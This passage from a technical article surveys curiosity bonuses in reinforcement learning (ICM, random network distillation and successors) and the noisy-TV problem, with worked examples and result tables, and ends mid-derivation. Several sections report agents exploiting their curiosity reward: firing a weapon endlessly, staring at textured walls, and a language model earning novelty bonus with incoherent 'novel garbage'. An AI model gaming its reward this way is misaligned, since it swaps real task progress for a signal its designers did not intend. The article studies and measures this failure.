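With b = 1 and a goal 200 steps away, β has to be below 0.005. The weight of 0.01 that Burda and colleagues used in their Atari tests would keep this agent at the television. They don't give the β they used in the maze, so it's hard to know how their maze agents compare with this one.

Discounting favours the television, because its bonus starts immediately and the goal's reward comes later. At γ = 0.99, a reward 200 steps away is worth 0.99^200, or about 0.13, and all future trips to the goal are together worth about 0.15. An extra bonus of β at every step is worth 100β, so the agent now leaves only if β is below about 0.0015. At γ = 0.999, the threshold goes back up to about 0.0045, because an agent that gives more weight to the distant future is easier to draw away from the television.

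All of this assumes that the agent has found the goal, since lowering β makes no difference before then. Until it does, the outcome depends on whether the agent comes across the television before it has explored much else, and whether unfamiliar rooms produce larger errors than the television does. It also depends on chance, because the policy still acts partly at random. One of the 32 copies may wander to the goal, and the reward of 1 then begins to compete with the television. This probably explains why some of the agents in the maze eventually succeeded, although Burda and colleagues didn't test it. A remote control that works everywhere may be so harmful because the agent can find it on its first step.

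Rescaling the bonus can change the balance between the bonus and the goal's reward during training. Burda and colleagues divided each bonus by a running estimate that falls if the bonuses shrink and become less variable as the model learns. The television's bonus hasn't shrunk, so dividing it by a smaller number makes it larger, while the goal is still worth exactly 1. The effect is like raising β halfway through training.

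In the maze they also rescaled the features so that each one varied by a similar amount within a batch of training data. This roughly limits the reward the television can give. A very bright screen can't produce an enormous error if its features have the same spread as everything else, but it can still produce a steady one.

The bonus that Stadie and colleagues used fades, so β × b eventually falls below 1/L, and an agent that knows where the goal is will then leave the unpredictable source.

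### How common the problem is

The effect doesn't appear in ordinary games, which suggests that it isn't universal. Most of what happens in an Atari game follows from the state of the game and the player's moves, and any randomness may be spread too evenly to attract an agent to one place. An agent that stands still to watch something may also die and have to start again.

But the games were a weak test because Burda and colleagues judged their agents mainly by score. A low score could mean that an agent was stuck at a source of noise or that it was exploring something worth no points. They gave inefficient exploration as one explanation for the worse-than-random scores in some games, but an agent trapped by noise could score just as badly.

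The malfunction in two-player *Pong*, in which the background colours changed at random, was almost a noisy television. It shows that an agent can reach a source of randomness that nobody put there on purpose, and researchers have since reported naturally occurring traps in some Atari games. The malfunction is not evidence that the agents were seeking the noise, because longer rallies already earned them more bonus, and the game stopped responding to their actions once the colours started changing.

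## Predicting only what the agent can affect

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) argues against predicting pixels, using the example of leaves moving in a breeze. No practical model can predict where every leaf will be in the next frame, so the leaves can hold a curious agent's attention as a television does, even though they make no difference to the agent. Pathak and colleagues propose keeping such things out of the features, so that the forward model never has to predict them.

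Pathak and colleagues sort the causes of change in an observation into three groups: things the agent controls, things it can't control but that can affect it (such as a vehicle someone else is driving), and things it can't control and that don't affect it (such as moving leaves). Good features would capture the first two groups and leave out the third. Designing such features by hand for every environment isn't practical, so they train a network to learn them by predicting the agent's actions.

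### The Intrinsic Curiosity Module

The design, which they call the Intrinsic Curiosity Module (ICM), has three parts. The encoder φ takes the current frame and the three before it, each 42 by 42 pixels in greyscale, and turns them into 288 features. The inverse model takes the features of two successive observations and gives a probability to each action that might have led from one to the other. Its loss is low when it gives a high probability to the action the agent really took:

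L_inverse = −log p( a_t | φ(o_t), φ(o_{t+1}) )

The forward model f works as in the earlier designs, with half the squared error as its loss:

L_forward = ½ ‖ f(φ(o_t), a_t) − φ(o_{t+1}) ‖²

The bonus is this same error multiplied by a scaling factor η. The inverse model therefore affects the reward only through the features it shapes.

Pathak and colleagues combine everything into one quantity to minimise:

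−λ × (expected total reward) + (1 − w) × L_inverse + w × L_forward

They set w to 0.2 and λ to 0.1. They write w as β, but it is unrelated to the β that weights the bonus against the extrinsic reward. If the inverse model gives the true action a probability of 0.7 and the squared error in feature space is 0.25, the two model losses are 0.357 and 0.125, which together contribute 0.8 × 0.357 + 0.2 × 0.125, or about 0.31.

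### Which losses train the encoder

The forward loss depends on the encoder, because the encoder produces both the forward model's input and its target. So the combined formula, read literally, trains the encoder on both model losses. But where the paper introduces the losses separately, it uses the forward loss only to train the forward model, and it describes the features as holding only information for predicting actions. The paper doesn't state explicitly which version the experiments used.

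A feature that is useless for guessing actions can remain in the encoder's output. The encoder starts with random weights, which let noise through. If only the inverse loss trains the encoder, the inverse model can learn to ignore a noisy feature, and the loss then no longer pushes the encoder to remove it. The bonus still counts the error on all 288 features, including those the inverse model ignores.

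Training the encoder on the forward loss as well as the inverse loss discourages it from encoding noise, because unpredictable features raise the forward loss. But the encoder can also lower the forward loss by shrinking its features. Halving every feature cuts that loss to a quarter, and the inverse model can double its weights to compensate. The bonus then falls by three-quarters although the agent has learned nothing about the world. The inverse loss still rules out the worst case, in which the encoder gives every screen the same features, because the inverse model couldn't predict the action from them.

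### What the argument assumes

The case for ICM is that noise unrelated to the agent's actions doesn't help the inverse model, so the features will not contain it. In terms of probabilities, the noise has to satisfy

p( action | rest of both observations, noise ) = p( action | rest of both observations )

The action and the noise must not affect each other. The policy takes the whole screen as input, so the noise can influence its actions. If the policy happens to turn left whenever a patch of static is bright, the static helps predict the action.

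Training also has to remove information the inverse model doesn't need, and whether it does depends on the losses used to train the encoder. Anything the agent should learn about must also help identify its action within a single step. Pathak and colleagues want the features to record a vehicle that someone else is driving, but the inverse loss rewards recording it only if it helps identify the agent's action.

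Suppose the agent picks one of the three boxes at random and sees the digit inside along with the box's colour, which is different for each box. The colour alone identifies the action, so the digit is redundant. If the encoder drops the digit, the coin flips in box C no longer produce a bonus, but neither does the unfamiliar 1 in box B, and the agent never learns what box B contains.

Without the colours, the digit is the only clue to which box the agent opened. After a 0, the agent opened box A with probability 2/3 and box C with probability 1/3. The encoder therefore has to keep the digit, and the error on the coin never falls below 0.25. ICM selects features by their connection with the action, which doesn't separate a learnable digit from a random one in either version.

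### Tests in VizDoom and Mario

Pathak and colleagues tested ICM in VizDoom, a research version of the game *Doom*, in a maze of nine rooms joined by corridors. The agent could move forward, left or right, or do nothing, and it earned a reward of 1 for finding a vest. An episode ended when the agent reached the vest or after 2,100 steps. They trained the policies with A3C, a standard algorithm that learns from many copies of a game at once, and compared ICM with A3C alone and with a version of ICM that predicted pixels. They ran each method three times per setting.

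In the "dense" setting, the agent started at random in one of 17 places, some of them near the vest. All three methods learned, and ICM learned fastest. In the "sparse" setting, the agent always started 270 steps from the vest by the shortest route. A3C without curiosity failed, while the two curious agents learned at a similar speed. In the "very sparse" setting, 350 steps away, only ICM succeeded, with a perfect score in 66% of runs, presumably two of the three.

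A control experiment tested whether the bonus carried real information by replacing it with random numbers from several distributions. None of the agents trained this way reached the vest.

They then replaced 40% of the image with white noise in the sparse setting. The paper's text reports a perfect score for ICM, though a caption says only that it succeeded "most of the times". The pixel-predicting agent, which had solved the same task without noise, did much worse.

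This is good evidence that the noise didn't overwhelm ICM's bonus. It is weaker evidence that ICM keeps an agent from getting stuck in front of a noisy TV, because the noise covered the same part of the screen wherever the agent went, so the agent couldn't see more of it by staying in a particular room.

The noise may also have given the pixel-predicting agent a reason to avoid the vest. It added a roughly constant amount to the bonus at every step, and finding the vest ended the episode, which stopped the bonus. At a discount factor of 0.99, an extra reward of 0.01 per step forever is worth as much as the vest. This effect doesn't require the agent to be attracted to any particular place, but its size is unknown because the paper doesn't give η.

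In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent had 14 actions and no reward except curiosity. It learned to cross more than 30% of the first level and to dodge and kill enemies. A pit at 38% of the level stopped it, because jumping the pit takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses.

Moving the trained agent to other levels exposed a separate weakness, which features that exclude noise don't fix. With no further training, the agent covered an average distance of 319 in the third level. After more training there on curiosity alone, the average fell to 97.5. Pathak and colleagues explain that the agent couldn't get past a hard section and had already learned to predict everything before it, so the bonus shrank almost to zero and the policy gradually deteriorated.

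### When noise reveals the action

The first condition of the argument fails when the agent has a remote control, because its actions can then change the noise. Suppose an agent in a maze can walk, turn, stand idle or press a button that switches a television to a random channel. Standing idle and pressing the button both leave the agent's view of the maze unchanged.

1. If the features leave out the television, the inverse model can't tell pressing from standing idle. When the agent does both equally often, the best guess is 1/2 and the loss on those steps is ln 2, or 0.69.
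2. If the features record the channel, the inverse model can compare the channel before and after. A change means that the agent pressed the button, and the loss falls almost to zero. Training therefore moves the encoder towards recording the channel.
3. The forward model now has to predict the features of a randomly chosen channel, so an error equal to their variance remains however long it trains.
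4. Walking and standing idle don't change the channel, and the errors on those actions shrink as the agent learns the maze. Pressing the button ends up earning the largest bonus.

A more accurate inverse model makes this problem worse. A single yes-or-no feature that splits the channels into two equal groups misses the half of button presses where the new channel is in the same group as the old one. To detect those presses, the model needs features that distinguish more channels, and these features contain more of the noise.

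ICM's encoder could avoid recording the channel. It sees four frames at once, so it could record only that the picture has just changed, which the forward model can predict from the button press. But recording the pictures themselves would reduce the inverse loss just as well. Training the encoder on the forward loss would favour recording only the change, or would at least shrink the features that record the channel. Rescaling all the features to vary by similar amounts, as Burda and colleagues did, would then undo the shrinking.

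In practice inverse-dynamics features have failed this test, both in the maze with the television and in *MountainCar*.

Savinov, Raichuk and colleagues (2018), in *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability*, found similar behaviour without adding a television to the environment. They trained ICM in DMLab, a 3D maze simulator whose standard actions include firing a weapon, and the agent learned to keep firing until it ran out of ammunition. They call this the "couch-potato" problem.

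The weapon explained only part of ICM's poor exploration. When Savinov and colleagues removed all task reward and scored agents by the area they covered, ICM scored 72, while the same learning algorithm with no bonus scored 191. Removing the firing action raised ICM's score only to 87. Based on the videos, they suspect that the agent stood close to richly textured walls, where a small movement changes the view most. If so, the agent was drawn to large changes in its view, even if those changes weren't random.

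But their version of ICM may differ slightly from the original. They list a forward-to-inverse ratio of 0.96 for DMLab, compared with 0.2 in their own VizDoom tests. If the ratio corresponds to w, the inverse loss had a weight of only 0.04 and did little to shape the features.

### What the features leave out

The opposite failure is that the encoder can drop things that matter because they don't reveal the action. Suppose cars cross a road in the maze, and a car that hits the agent sends it back to the start. The movement of the walls across the screen is enough for the inverse model to infer whether the agent walked or turned. The position of the cars adds nothing, so the encoder can drop it. The forward model then makes the same predictions whether or not a car is coming, and the agent gets no bonus for learning when it is safe to cross.

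Omitting the cars from the features can also create noise. The features still show the agent's surroundings, so they change suddenly and sharply when a car hits the agent. The forward model can't predict when this will happen because its input doesn't include the cars. Even if the traffic follows an exact timetable, the collisions look random in feature space, and the agent could keep earning a bonus by standing in the road.

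Delayed effects have the same problem. If a switch opens a door in another room, the observations just before and after the agent uses the switch don't show the door.

The next observation often contains little information even about the action itself. Ermolov and Sebe (2020), in *Latent World Models For Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, trained an inverse model on 400,000 observations of random play in *Montezuma's Revenge*. It predicted the action correctly about 15% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. Many actions probably look the same at any given moment. For example, pressing "jump" in mid-air may do nothing. The inverse loss is therefore a weak training signal for the features.

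### Measuring novelty in steps

Savinov and colleagues judge novelty by how many steps separate the current observation from what the agent has already seen, rather than by predicting the future. If switching the TV channel takes one step, the new picture is only one step from the old one, so it shouldn't count as a discovery, however different it looks.

Their agent can't measure these distances directly, so it trains a network on pairs of observations from its own experience to distinguish those up to five actions apart from those much further apart. The agent keeps a memory of up to 200 observations, and the network scores how likely it is that the current observation is within a few steps of each one. The agent takes the 90th percentile of these scores, because the maximum would be too sensitive to a single mistake. The bonus is proportional to 0.5 minus this percentile. The agent adds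 an observation to the memory if its bonus is positive, and empties the memory at the end of each episode.

They tested this with a television that filled the lower right quarter of the agent's view with noise. In one version the noise changed at every step, and in another it changed only when the agent used a special action. The scores below are averages over 30 runs in DMLab mazes in which the agent starts well away from the goal and earns 10 points each time it gets there. The last row is a reference method that uses the agent's true position and rewards it for visiting new areas.

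| Bonus | No television | Noise at every step | Noise on an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 8.7 | 6.1 |
| ICM | 11.2 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| Reachability, network trained beforehand | 24.7 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| Reachability, network trained during play | 40.5 | 26.0 | 12.5 |
| Area covered, from true position | 54.3 | 35.5 | 35.4 |

Action noise weakens the reachability bonus but doesn't defeat it, since both versions still score higher than ICM and the agent without a bonus. The last row helps show how much of the loss is due to the bonus, because its bonus is based on true position, which the noise doesn't affect. Its score still falls from 54.3 to about 35, and that drop must come from the noise making the image harder for the policy to use. The version of the reachability bonus trained during play earned 75% of the last row's score without the television, 73% of its score in the same condition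 with noise at every step, and only 35% when the agent controlled the noise.

A likely reason is that the picture indicates how far apart in time two observations are. When the noise changes at every step, even neighbouring observations have different pictures, and the network learns that the picture is irrelevant. But if a random agent has ten actions and one of them changes the picture, the picture stays the same for five steps with probability 0.9^5, or 59%, and for 25 steps with probability 7%. Two observations with the same picture are then probably close together in time, so the network may learn to treat a different picture as a sign of distance, which would make changing the picture look like travelling.

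Tests with pictures of animals fit this explanation. With more pictures, each one is less likely to reappear by chance, which makes it a better clue to time. As the number of pictures rose from 3 to 30, the score of the version trained beforehand fell from 13.8 to 7.4, barely above the 6.3 that the agent earned without a bonus.

### Pulling neighbouring frames together

Ermolov and Sebe keep the prediction error but train the encoder using how close frames are in time instead of the agent's actions. The encoder turns each frame into 32 features, and training makes the features of frames one or two steps apart more similar. Giving every frame the same features would satisfy that goal perfectly, so they also transform each batch so that all features vary by the same amount and are uncorrelated. A forward model with a memory of earlier frames predicts the next frame's features, and its error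 is the bonus.

Their agent had the best score in four of six Atari games with sparse rewards, against published results for five other methods, including ICM. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it scored 2,276 against ICM's 161. In *Solaris*, however, it had the lowest score of the six methods, 1,268 against ICM's 2,453.

They didn't test a television, but they argue that if one shows random pictures, training will pull the features of successive pictures together until all the features lie near their average, which the forward model can easily predict. This argument is persuasive for noise that changes at every step. ICM's features also keep the channel because its encoder is trained to help guess actions, and that reason doesn't apply to this encoder.

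A remote control could still cause trouble, because the channel stays the same until the agent presses the button. Suppose a feature with a variance of 1 records the channel, and the agent switches to an unrelated channel with probability q at each step. The average squared difference between the feature's values in neighbouring frames is then 2q. If the feature records noise that changes at every step, this average is 2, and the encoder will drop the feature if it can find 32 that change more slowly. If the agent changes the channel only once in a hundred steps, the average is 0.02, which may make the channel one of the slowest-changing features and lead the encoder to keep it.

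Pressing the button would then earn a bonus, so the agent would press it more often. But frequent presses make the channel change faster, so further training may remove the channel from the features, which would also remove the bonus. The agent might then stop seeking out the button, or settle at a rate of pressing just low enough for the channel to stay in the features.

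## Random network distillation

Keeping a noisy TV from affecting a forward model is hard because the model has to predict the future, and any randomness in its features causes permanent error. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a bonus, RND, that doesn't require predicting the future. The bonus is the error of a network that learns to copy the output of a second network with fixed random weights. The correct output for a given image is always the same, so the predictor can learn it even when the image appeared by chance.

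### Copying a random network

The target network g turns an observation into a list of numbers with no particular meaning, like the random features in the large-scale study. The predictor network h trains to produce those numbers too, using only observations that the agent has met. The bonus is the remaining difference:

r_intrinsic = ‖ h(o_{t+1}) − g(o_{t+1}) ‖²

1. The policy picks an action, and the environment returns the next observation.
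2. Both networks process that observation, and their squared difference becomes the bonus.
3. After a batch of steps, the predictor trains on observations from the batch, which lowers its error on them.
4. The policy trains on the bonus together with the reward from the game.

The bonus depends on the observation the agent reaches, not on the previous observation or the action it took to get there.

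RND relies on neural networks making smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data. Burda and colleagues checked this by training a predictor on many images of handwritten zeros and a varying number of images of one other digit. The zeros stood for familiar places and the other digit for a rarely visited one. The predictor's error on new images of the rarer digit fell as it was trained on more examples of that digit.

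The method would fail with a perfect learner, which could work out the target's weights and predict the target's output everywhere. The bonus would then disappear even in places the agent had never visited. The digit experiment suggests that ordinary training doesn't generalise this far.

Because the target network never trains, it can't adapt to the scale of its inputs. If the inputs vary too little, its output hardly changes from one image to the next. Burda and colleagues therefore subtract each pixel's running average, divide by its running standard deviation and clip the result to between −5 and 5. As in the large-scale study, they use a random agent to estimate the initial averages and standard deviations, and they also rescale the bonus.

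Rescaling the pixels can magnify weak noise. If a pixel's brightness only ever switches at random between 0.50 and 0.51, rescaling turns those values into −1 and +1, the same values it gives a pixel that flickers between black and white.

### Two streams of reward

The large-scale study let the sum of rewards continue through a player's death. The RND paper does the same for the bonus, since an agent that dies while trying a risky jump can still make discoveries in its next game and loses only the time it takes to replay the familiar opening. The sum of the game's own rewards ends at death, because otherwise an agent could collect a reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat this forever.

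Burda and colleagues combined the two rules by giving the agent two value heads, which are separate outputs of one network. One head estimates the future reward from the game, the other estimates the future bonus, and their sum guides the policy. The reward and the bonus can then have different discount factors. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, raising the reward's factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved the score, but raising the bonus's factor as well lowered it. With a factor of 0.999, a reward 200 steps away keeps 82% of its value.

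The second head did not help by itself. When both streams ended at death, a single head did slightly better than two. Letting the bonus continue past death led the agent to find more rooms but made little difference to its average score.

### Which errors remain

Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction can be wrong. The table shows which of them can affect each kind of bonus.

| Source of error | Forward model | RND |
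|---|---|---|
| Too few similar observations in the training data | Yes | Yes |
| Randomness in the target | Yes | No |
| Missing information, or a model too limited to fit the target | Yes | No |
| Training that fails to find the best available model | Yes | Yes |

Prediction error can be high because the predictor has seen few similar observations, because the target is random, because the predictor lacks the information or capacity to match the target, or because it was poorly trained. Only the first is a reason to explore. RND removes the second because its target network g gives one fixed output for each observation. It removes the third because the predictor receives the same observation as g, and the designer can give it an architecture that can represent g exactly. The fourth remains, since training may still fail to make the predictor match g.

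In the box example, suppose the agent can see which box it has opened, so that each combination of box and digit is a separate image. Suppose also that the squared error on a new image is 1, and that each visit halves the gap between predictor and target for that image alone. Box B always shows the same image, so it yields rewards of 1, 1/4, 1/16 and so on, which total at most 4/3. Box C has two images, so its rewards total at most 8/3. The reward from each box therefore shrinks toward zero, and the agent stops seeking out either one.

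An RND agent would also stop getting rewards for observing things it hasn't understood. The lamp that repeats off, off, on, on has only two images, and once both are familiar, RND gives no reward for learning the pattern. An agent can recognize every room of a building and get no reward for finding out which switch opens which door. This departs from Schmidhuber's aim of training better world models.

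### A soft visit count

Older methods give an agent a bonus that shrinks each time it visits a state, such as 1/n or 1/√n after n visits. Exact counts are little use in a video game, where most screens appear only once. RND behaves like an approximate count because training on one screen also lowers the prediction error on similar screens.

Zanger, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference*, give a formula that makes this precise for infinitely wide networks with a specially constructed target. Let ρ be the similarity between two observations, as the network's training dynamics measure it, on a scale where identical observations have a similarity of 1. If the initial expected squared error is also 1 and the predictor trains fully on one observation, the formula gives an expected squared error on the other of

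1 − ρ²

A near-duplicate with ρ = 0.9 keeps 19% of its bonus, an observation with ρ = 0.5 keeps 75%, and one with ρ = 0 keeps all of it.

The same mathematics supports reading the bonus as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Burda and colleagues connected RND with a method that Ian Osband and colleagues proposed in 2018, which trains an ensemble of networks. Each member is the sum of a fixed random network, called its prior, and a trainable network. Training fits every sum to the data, so the members agree where there are data and differ elsewhere. If the correct answer is always zero, the trainable part has to learn the negative of its prior, which amounts to copying a random network. Each number in RND's output can then stand for one member of an ensemble, and the average squared error estimates how much the members vary. Kamil Ciosek and colleagues developed this idea in *Conservative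 Uncertainty Estimation by Fitting Prior Networks* (2020), which proposes copying random networks as an alternative to training an ensemble.

Zanger and colleagues explain why uncertainty about a function that is zero everywhere can tell an agent something useful. They prove that for infinitely wide, fully trained networks, RND's expected squared error equals the variance of an ordinary ensemble, apart from a constant factor of 2. In their formula, that variance depends on the training inputs but not on their labels, so RND can use made-up labels and get the same result. In a numerical check with ten training points, the difference between the two measures shrank as the networks became wider. The theory does not cover networks of realistic width, which learn new features as they train.

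The proof supports using RND to measure how well the training data cover an observation. RND cannot measure uncertainty about what will happen after that observation.

Researchers have also used RND in offline reinforcement learning, where its prediction error serves as a penalty instead of a bonus. The agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't try actions out, so it should avoid actions that the data don't cover. Earlier work had found RND too poor at telling familiar actions from unfamiliar ones. Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, traced the problem to the way the random network combined states with actions, which made the penalty hard for the policy to minimise. When they combined states and actions differently, RND performed about as well as ensembles on a standard set of offline tasks.

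### Montezuma's Revenge

The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has 24 rooms full of deadly obstacles, and even a perfect player can need hundreds of steps to get from one reward to the next. The best earlier exploration methods had found about half the rooms. RND agents with no access to the score consistently found more than half, and one found 21.

In experiments that included the game score as a reward, Burda and colleagues compared RND with two baselines that used the same learning algorithm. One had no bonus, and the other had a bonus for the prediction error of a forward model in a random feature space. Standard training runs lasted 1.97 billion frames, or about a year of play at normal speed.

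| Agent or reference | Average score |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 2,497 |
| Forward-model error | 400 |
| RND | 8,152 |
| Best earlier result | 3,700 |
| Average human | 4,753 |

Training on 1,024 parallel copies of the game, for about 16 billion frames in total, raised RND's average score to 10,070. The best run used only 32 copies but trained for longer than usual. It visited all 24 rooms, completed the first level once and scored 17,500. Results varied a lot between random seeds, partly because an early choice, such as whether to leave the first room to the left or the right, can determine much of what follows.

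The forward-model agent is the most useful comparison for the noisy-TV problem, because it differed from the RND agent only in its prediction task. By the end of training, it was moving back and forth between two rooms. The experiment had no added television, but it used "sticky actions", which means that the game ignored the agent's choice a quarter of the time and repeated its previous action. This randomness meant that, near a doorway, the forward model couldn't predict whether the next screen would show the old room or the new one, so its error stayed high. RND gave almost no reward for either room, because both were familiar images. Burda and colleagues saw similar behaviour from the forward-model agent in *Private Eye* and *Pitfall!*.

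RND's advantage varied by game. The RND agent scored far more than the agent without a bonus in *Private Eye* and *Venture*, but only somewhat more in *Gravitar* and about the same in *Solaris*. In *Pitfall!*, neither agent found any positive reward.

Once the agents had collected all the rewards they could reach reliably, they often kept interacting with dangerous objects, for example by jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that the agents did this because such moments are hard to reach and therefore rare in the predictor's training data.

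Poor long-term planning was a more serious limit. The first level of *Montezuma's Revenge* has four keys and six doors, and each key works only once. To finish the level, the player has to save two keys for the last two doors and leave easier doors closed, even though opening them gives an immediate reward. The bonus for saving keys was too small to outweigh that reward, so the agents completed the level only occasionally, by luck.

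Go-Explore, which Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues described in *First return, then explore* (2021), has since averaged more than 43,000 points. It keeps an archive of places it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. The version that achieved that score got back to those places by reloading saved game states, a shortcut that RND doesn't use.

### When the images themselves are random

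Sticky actions make the next observation uncertain, but each observation is still an ordinary game screen. Burda and colleagues did not test RND on observations that contain noise. The target network always produces the same output for a given image, which helps only if the agent sees that image or similar ones again.

A television whose picture is set by one random bit shows only two images, and the predictor soon learns both. With 200 random bits, there are 2^200 possible images, about 1.6 × 10^60, so in practice none repeats. The bonus for watching it then depends on how well the predictor generalises from the images it was trained on to new ones.

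In the easiest case, both networks are linear, so each of the 200 pixels contributes separately to the output. Each new image gives the predictor one more independent equation. After n images, the expected error is 1 − n/200 of its initial value, and after 200 linearly independent images, the predictor gives the correct output for every image the television could show. At the other extreme, a predictor that stored a separate answer for each image would learn nothing about the next one, and the bonus would never fall.

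Real networks lie somewhere in between. Their outputs also depend on combinations of pixels, and 200 pixels form 19,900 pairs and more than 1.3 million triples. The bonus would therefore probably drop quickly at first, as the predictor learns the simple contributions, and then very slowly. Even a small remaining bonus can attract the agent if the rest of the world has become more familiar than the static.

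Strictly speaking, this error comes from too little data, which is the only source of error that a curiosity bonus is supposed to reward. With enough images, the predictor could learn the target's response to all of them, but the agent would still be watching the screen when training ended. Researchers have since found that noise can trap RND agents, and a grid-world experiment has compared RND on the true state with RND on the observation. Both results are best discussed with the methods that estimate noise.

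### Making the bonus a better count

Yang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation*, identify two other faults in RND. Before training, some observations have much larger errors than others by chance, although all are equally new. After long training, most errors are so small that the bonus is nearly the same for an observation the agent has seen ten times as for one it has seen a thousand times.

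DRND deliberately adds randomness to the prediction target by using N random target networks. Each time the agent meets an observation, the algorithm picks one of the N outputs at random and trains the predictor towards it. The best prediction after n visits is the average of the n outputs picked so far. This average converges to the mean of all N outputs at a known rate, so DRND can estimate the number of visits from the distance between the two.

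Suppose the targets' outputs for an observation have mean μ and variance σ². If f is the average of n random picks, then the expected value of f² is μ² + σ²/n. Rearranging gives a quantity whose expected value is exactly 1/n:

y = (f² − μ²) / σ²

DRND's bonus combines the squared distance between f and μ, which is more useful early in training, with the square root of y, which is more useful later.

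The estimate y is unreliable after only a few visits. If two targets output 0 and 2, then μ = 1 and σ² = 1. After one visit, f is either 0 or 2, so y is either −1 or 3. These values average to 1, which is correct, but neither is close to 1, and −1 has no real square root. A real predictor also only approximates the average of its past targets.

Yang and colleagues tested the bonus on 100 randomly chosen data distributions. Before training, DRND's bonuses were closer to uniform than RND's (KL divergence of 0.007 versus 0.038). After training, they were closer to 1/√n (0.048 versus 0.095), though the results varied widely between distributions. DRND also learned faster than RND and scored higher in *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Gravitar* and *Venture*.

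Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*, replace the N networks with a normal distribution. For each observation, a fixed random network supplies the mean μ, and the algorithm draws a new target from the distribution at every visit. The method, RDD, estimates 1/n with

z = (f − μ)² / σ²

In the example with outputs 0 and 2, z equals 1 after the first visit whichever output comes up. z is never negative, and Fang and colleagues prove that it varies less than y when the targets follow a normal distribution. Their bonus is the squared distance (f − μ)² itself, averaged over the outputs.

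They also derive an upper limit on the bonus, the sum of σ²/n and a term for the gap between the current predictor and the best possible one. This limit is less informative than it looks, because under their assumption that the current predictor is fixed, the second term equals the bonus plus another σ²/n. The limit is therefore just the bonus itself plus 2σ²/n. The stronger argument for RDD is that the bonus falls as 1/n when the predictor actually averages its targets.

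Their experiments ran each method five times per game. The last column gives the scores from the original RND paper.

| Game | RND, rerun | DRND | RDD | RND, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 5,494 | 6,829 | 8,239 | 8,152 |
| *Private Eye* | 3,318 | 6,057 | 11,223 | 8,666 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,130 | 3,875 | 3,342 | 3,906 |

Both successors beat RND in all three games in the comparison. But the comparison used a rerun of RND that scored well below the original in every game. The original RND's scores matched RDD's in *Montezuma's Revenge* and beat them in *Gravitar*, so differences in training could account for much of the apparent progress.

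Counting visits more accurately doesn't solve the problem of the 200-bit television. If no image ever repeats, an exact count treats every image as a first visit and gives it the full bonus. RND's tendency to confuse similar images may even help here, because training on one pattern of static can slightly lower the bonus for the next.

### Rewarding novel answers from language models

Developers often train language models on problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. The model writes several answers to a question, and training makes the correct ones more likely. On a hard question, every answer may be wrong, so the reward is sparse.

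Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Navigate the Unknown*, add an RND bonus to this training. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) lists the method as i-MENTOR, and a later version of the paper calls it IMAGINE. It differs from RND in games in three ways:

- The two small networks process a question and its complete answer together and give one bonus for the whole text. A bonus for every word would be expensive, and the predictor would see far more short openings than long answers.
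- Only wrong answers receive the bonus, so exploration concentrates on the questions that the model can't yet solve.
- The bonus enters after the algorithm has compared the answers with one another.

The order matters because GRPO, a common training algorithm, scores each answer relative to its group's average. Suppose one of four answers is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the novelty bonuses are 0.1 for the correct answer and 1.8, 1.6 and 1.2 for the others. Adding the bonuses before the comparison gives totals of 1.1, 1.8, 1.6 and 1.2, with an average of 1.425. The correct answer is then below average, so training would make it less likely. Adding the bonuses after the comparison avoids this.

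It doesn't prevent training from favouring a wrong answer. In the same group, GRPO gives the correct answer a score of about 1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. Any bonus above 0.58 makes a wrong answer's score positive, so the model becomes more likely to repeat that answer.

With a 3-billion-parameter model, the bonus raised accuracy from 38.7% to 47.4% on a puzzle about combining four numbers to reach a given total. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the gain was smaller, from 80.8% to 82.5%. Gao and colleagues also report a 22% relative improvement on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, from 30% to 36.7%. The competition has 30 problems, so this amounts to two more correct answers.

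A language model can always write something it has never written before, so its own output is a possible source of action noise. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* notes that bonuses for individual words can reward incoherent text. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, found the same problem with bonuses for whole answers. When every answer could earn their RND bonus, training became unstable because the model could raise its reward with "novel garbage". They therefore gave the bonus only to correct answers, the opposite of the rule in IMAGINE.

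Even then, adding the bonus directly to training made results slightly worse. A 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 45.1% on five mathematics benchmarks with the bonus, compared with 45.6% after ordinary training. With the bonus, its scores on tests of general abilities, such as knowledge and logic, also fell slightly below their level before this training. The reward depends only on mathematics, so it can't correct losses in other abilities.

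To solve this, Punjwani and Goldblum train a separate explorer model with the bonus, keep only its correct and well-formed answers, and train a student model on the shortest one for each problem. The student then continues with ordinary training and never receives the bonus. With several explorers and four rounds, the student reached 51.8% with the same number of reinforcement-learning updates. Replacing RND with either of two other novelty bonuses lowered average accuracy by at most 1.6 points, still above that of ordinary training. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from keeping the explorer separate.

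## Rewarding learning progress instead of error

RND avoids permanent error by not predicting the future. An older remedy keeps the forward model but changes the reward. In *Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (1991), Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the fall in the model's error, now called learning progress, instead of the error itself. The agent then gets no reward for random static or for transitions the model already predicts perfectly, because the error doesn't fall in either case.

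Progress is harder to measure than error. One observation is enough to compute an error, but progress is the difference between an older model's error and a newer model's error, and random outcomes add noise to both. Most work since 1991 has been about which two errors to compare.

### Progress on the three boxes

Let E_n be the expected squared error on a box after n visits, measured on a digit that the agent hasn't yet added to its tally. The progress from one more visit is E_n − E_{n+1}, and over many visits the middle terms cancel:

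(E_0 − E_1) + (E_1 − E_2) + … = E_0 − E_final

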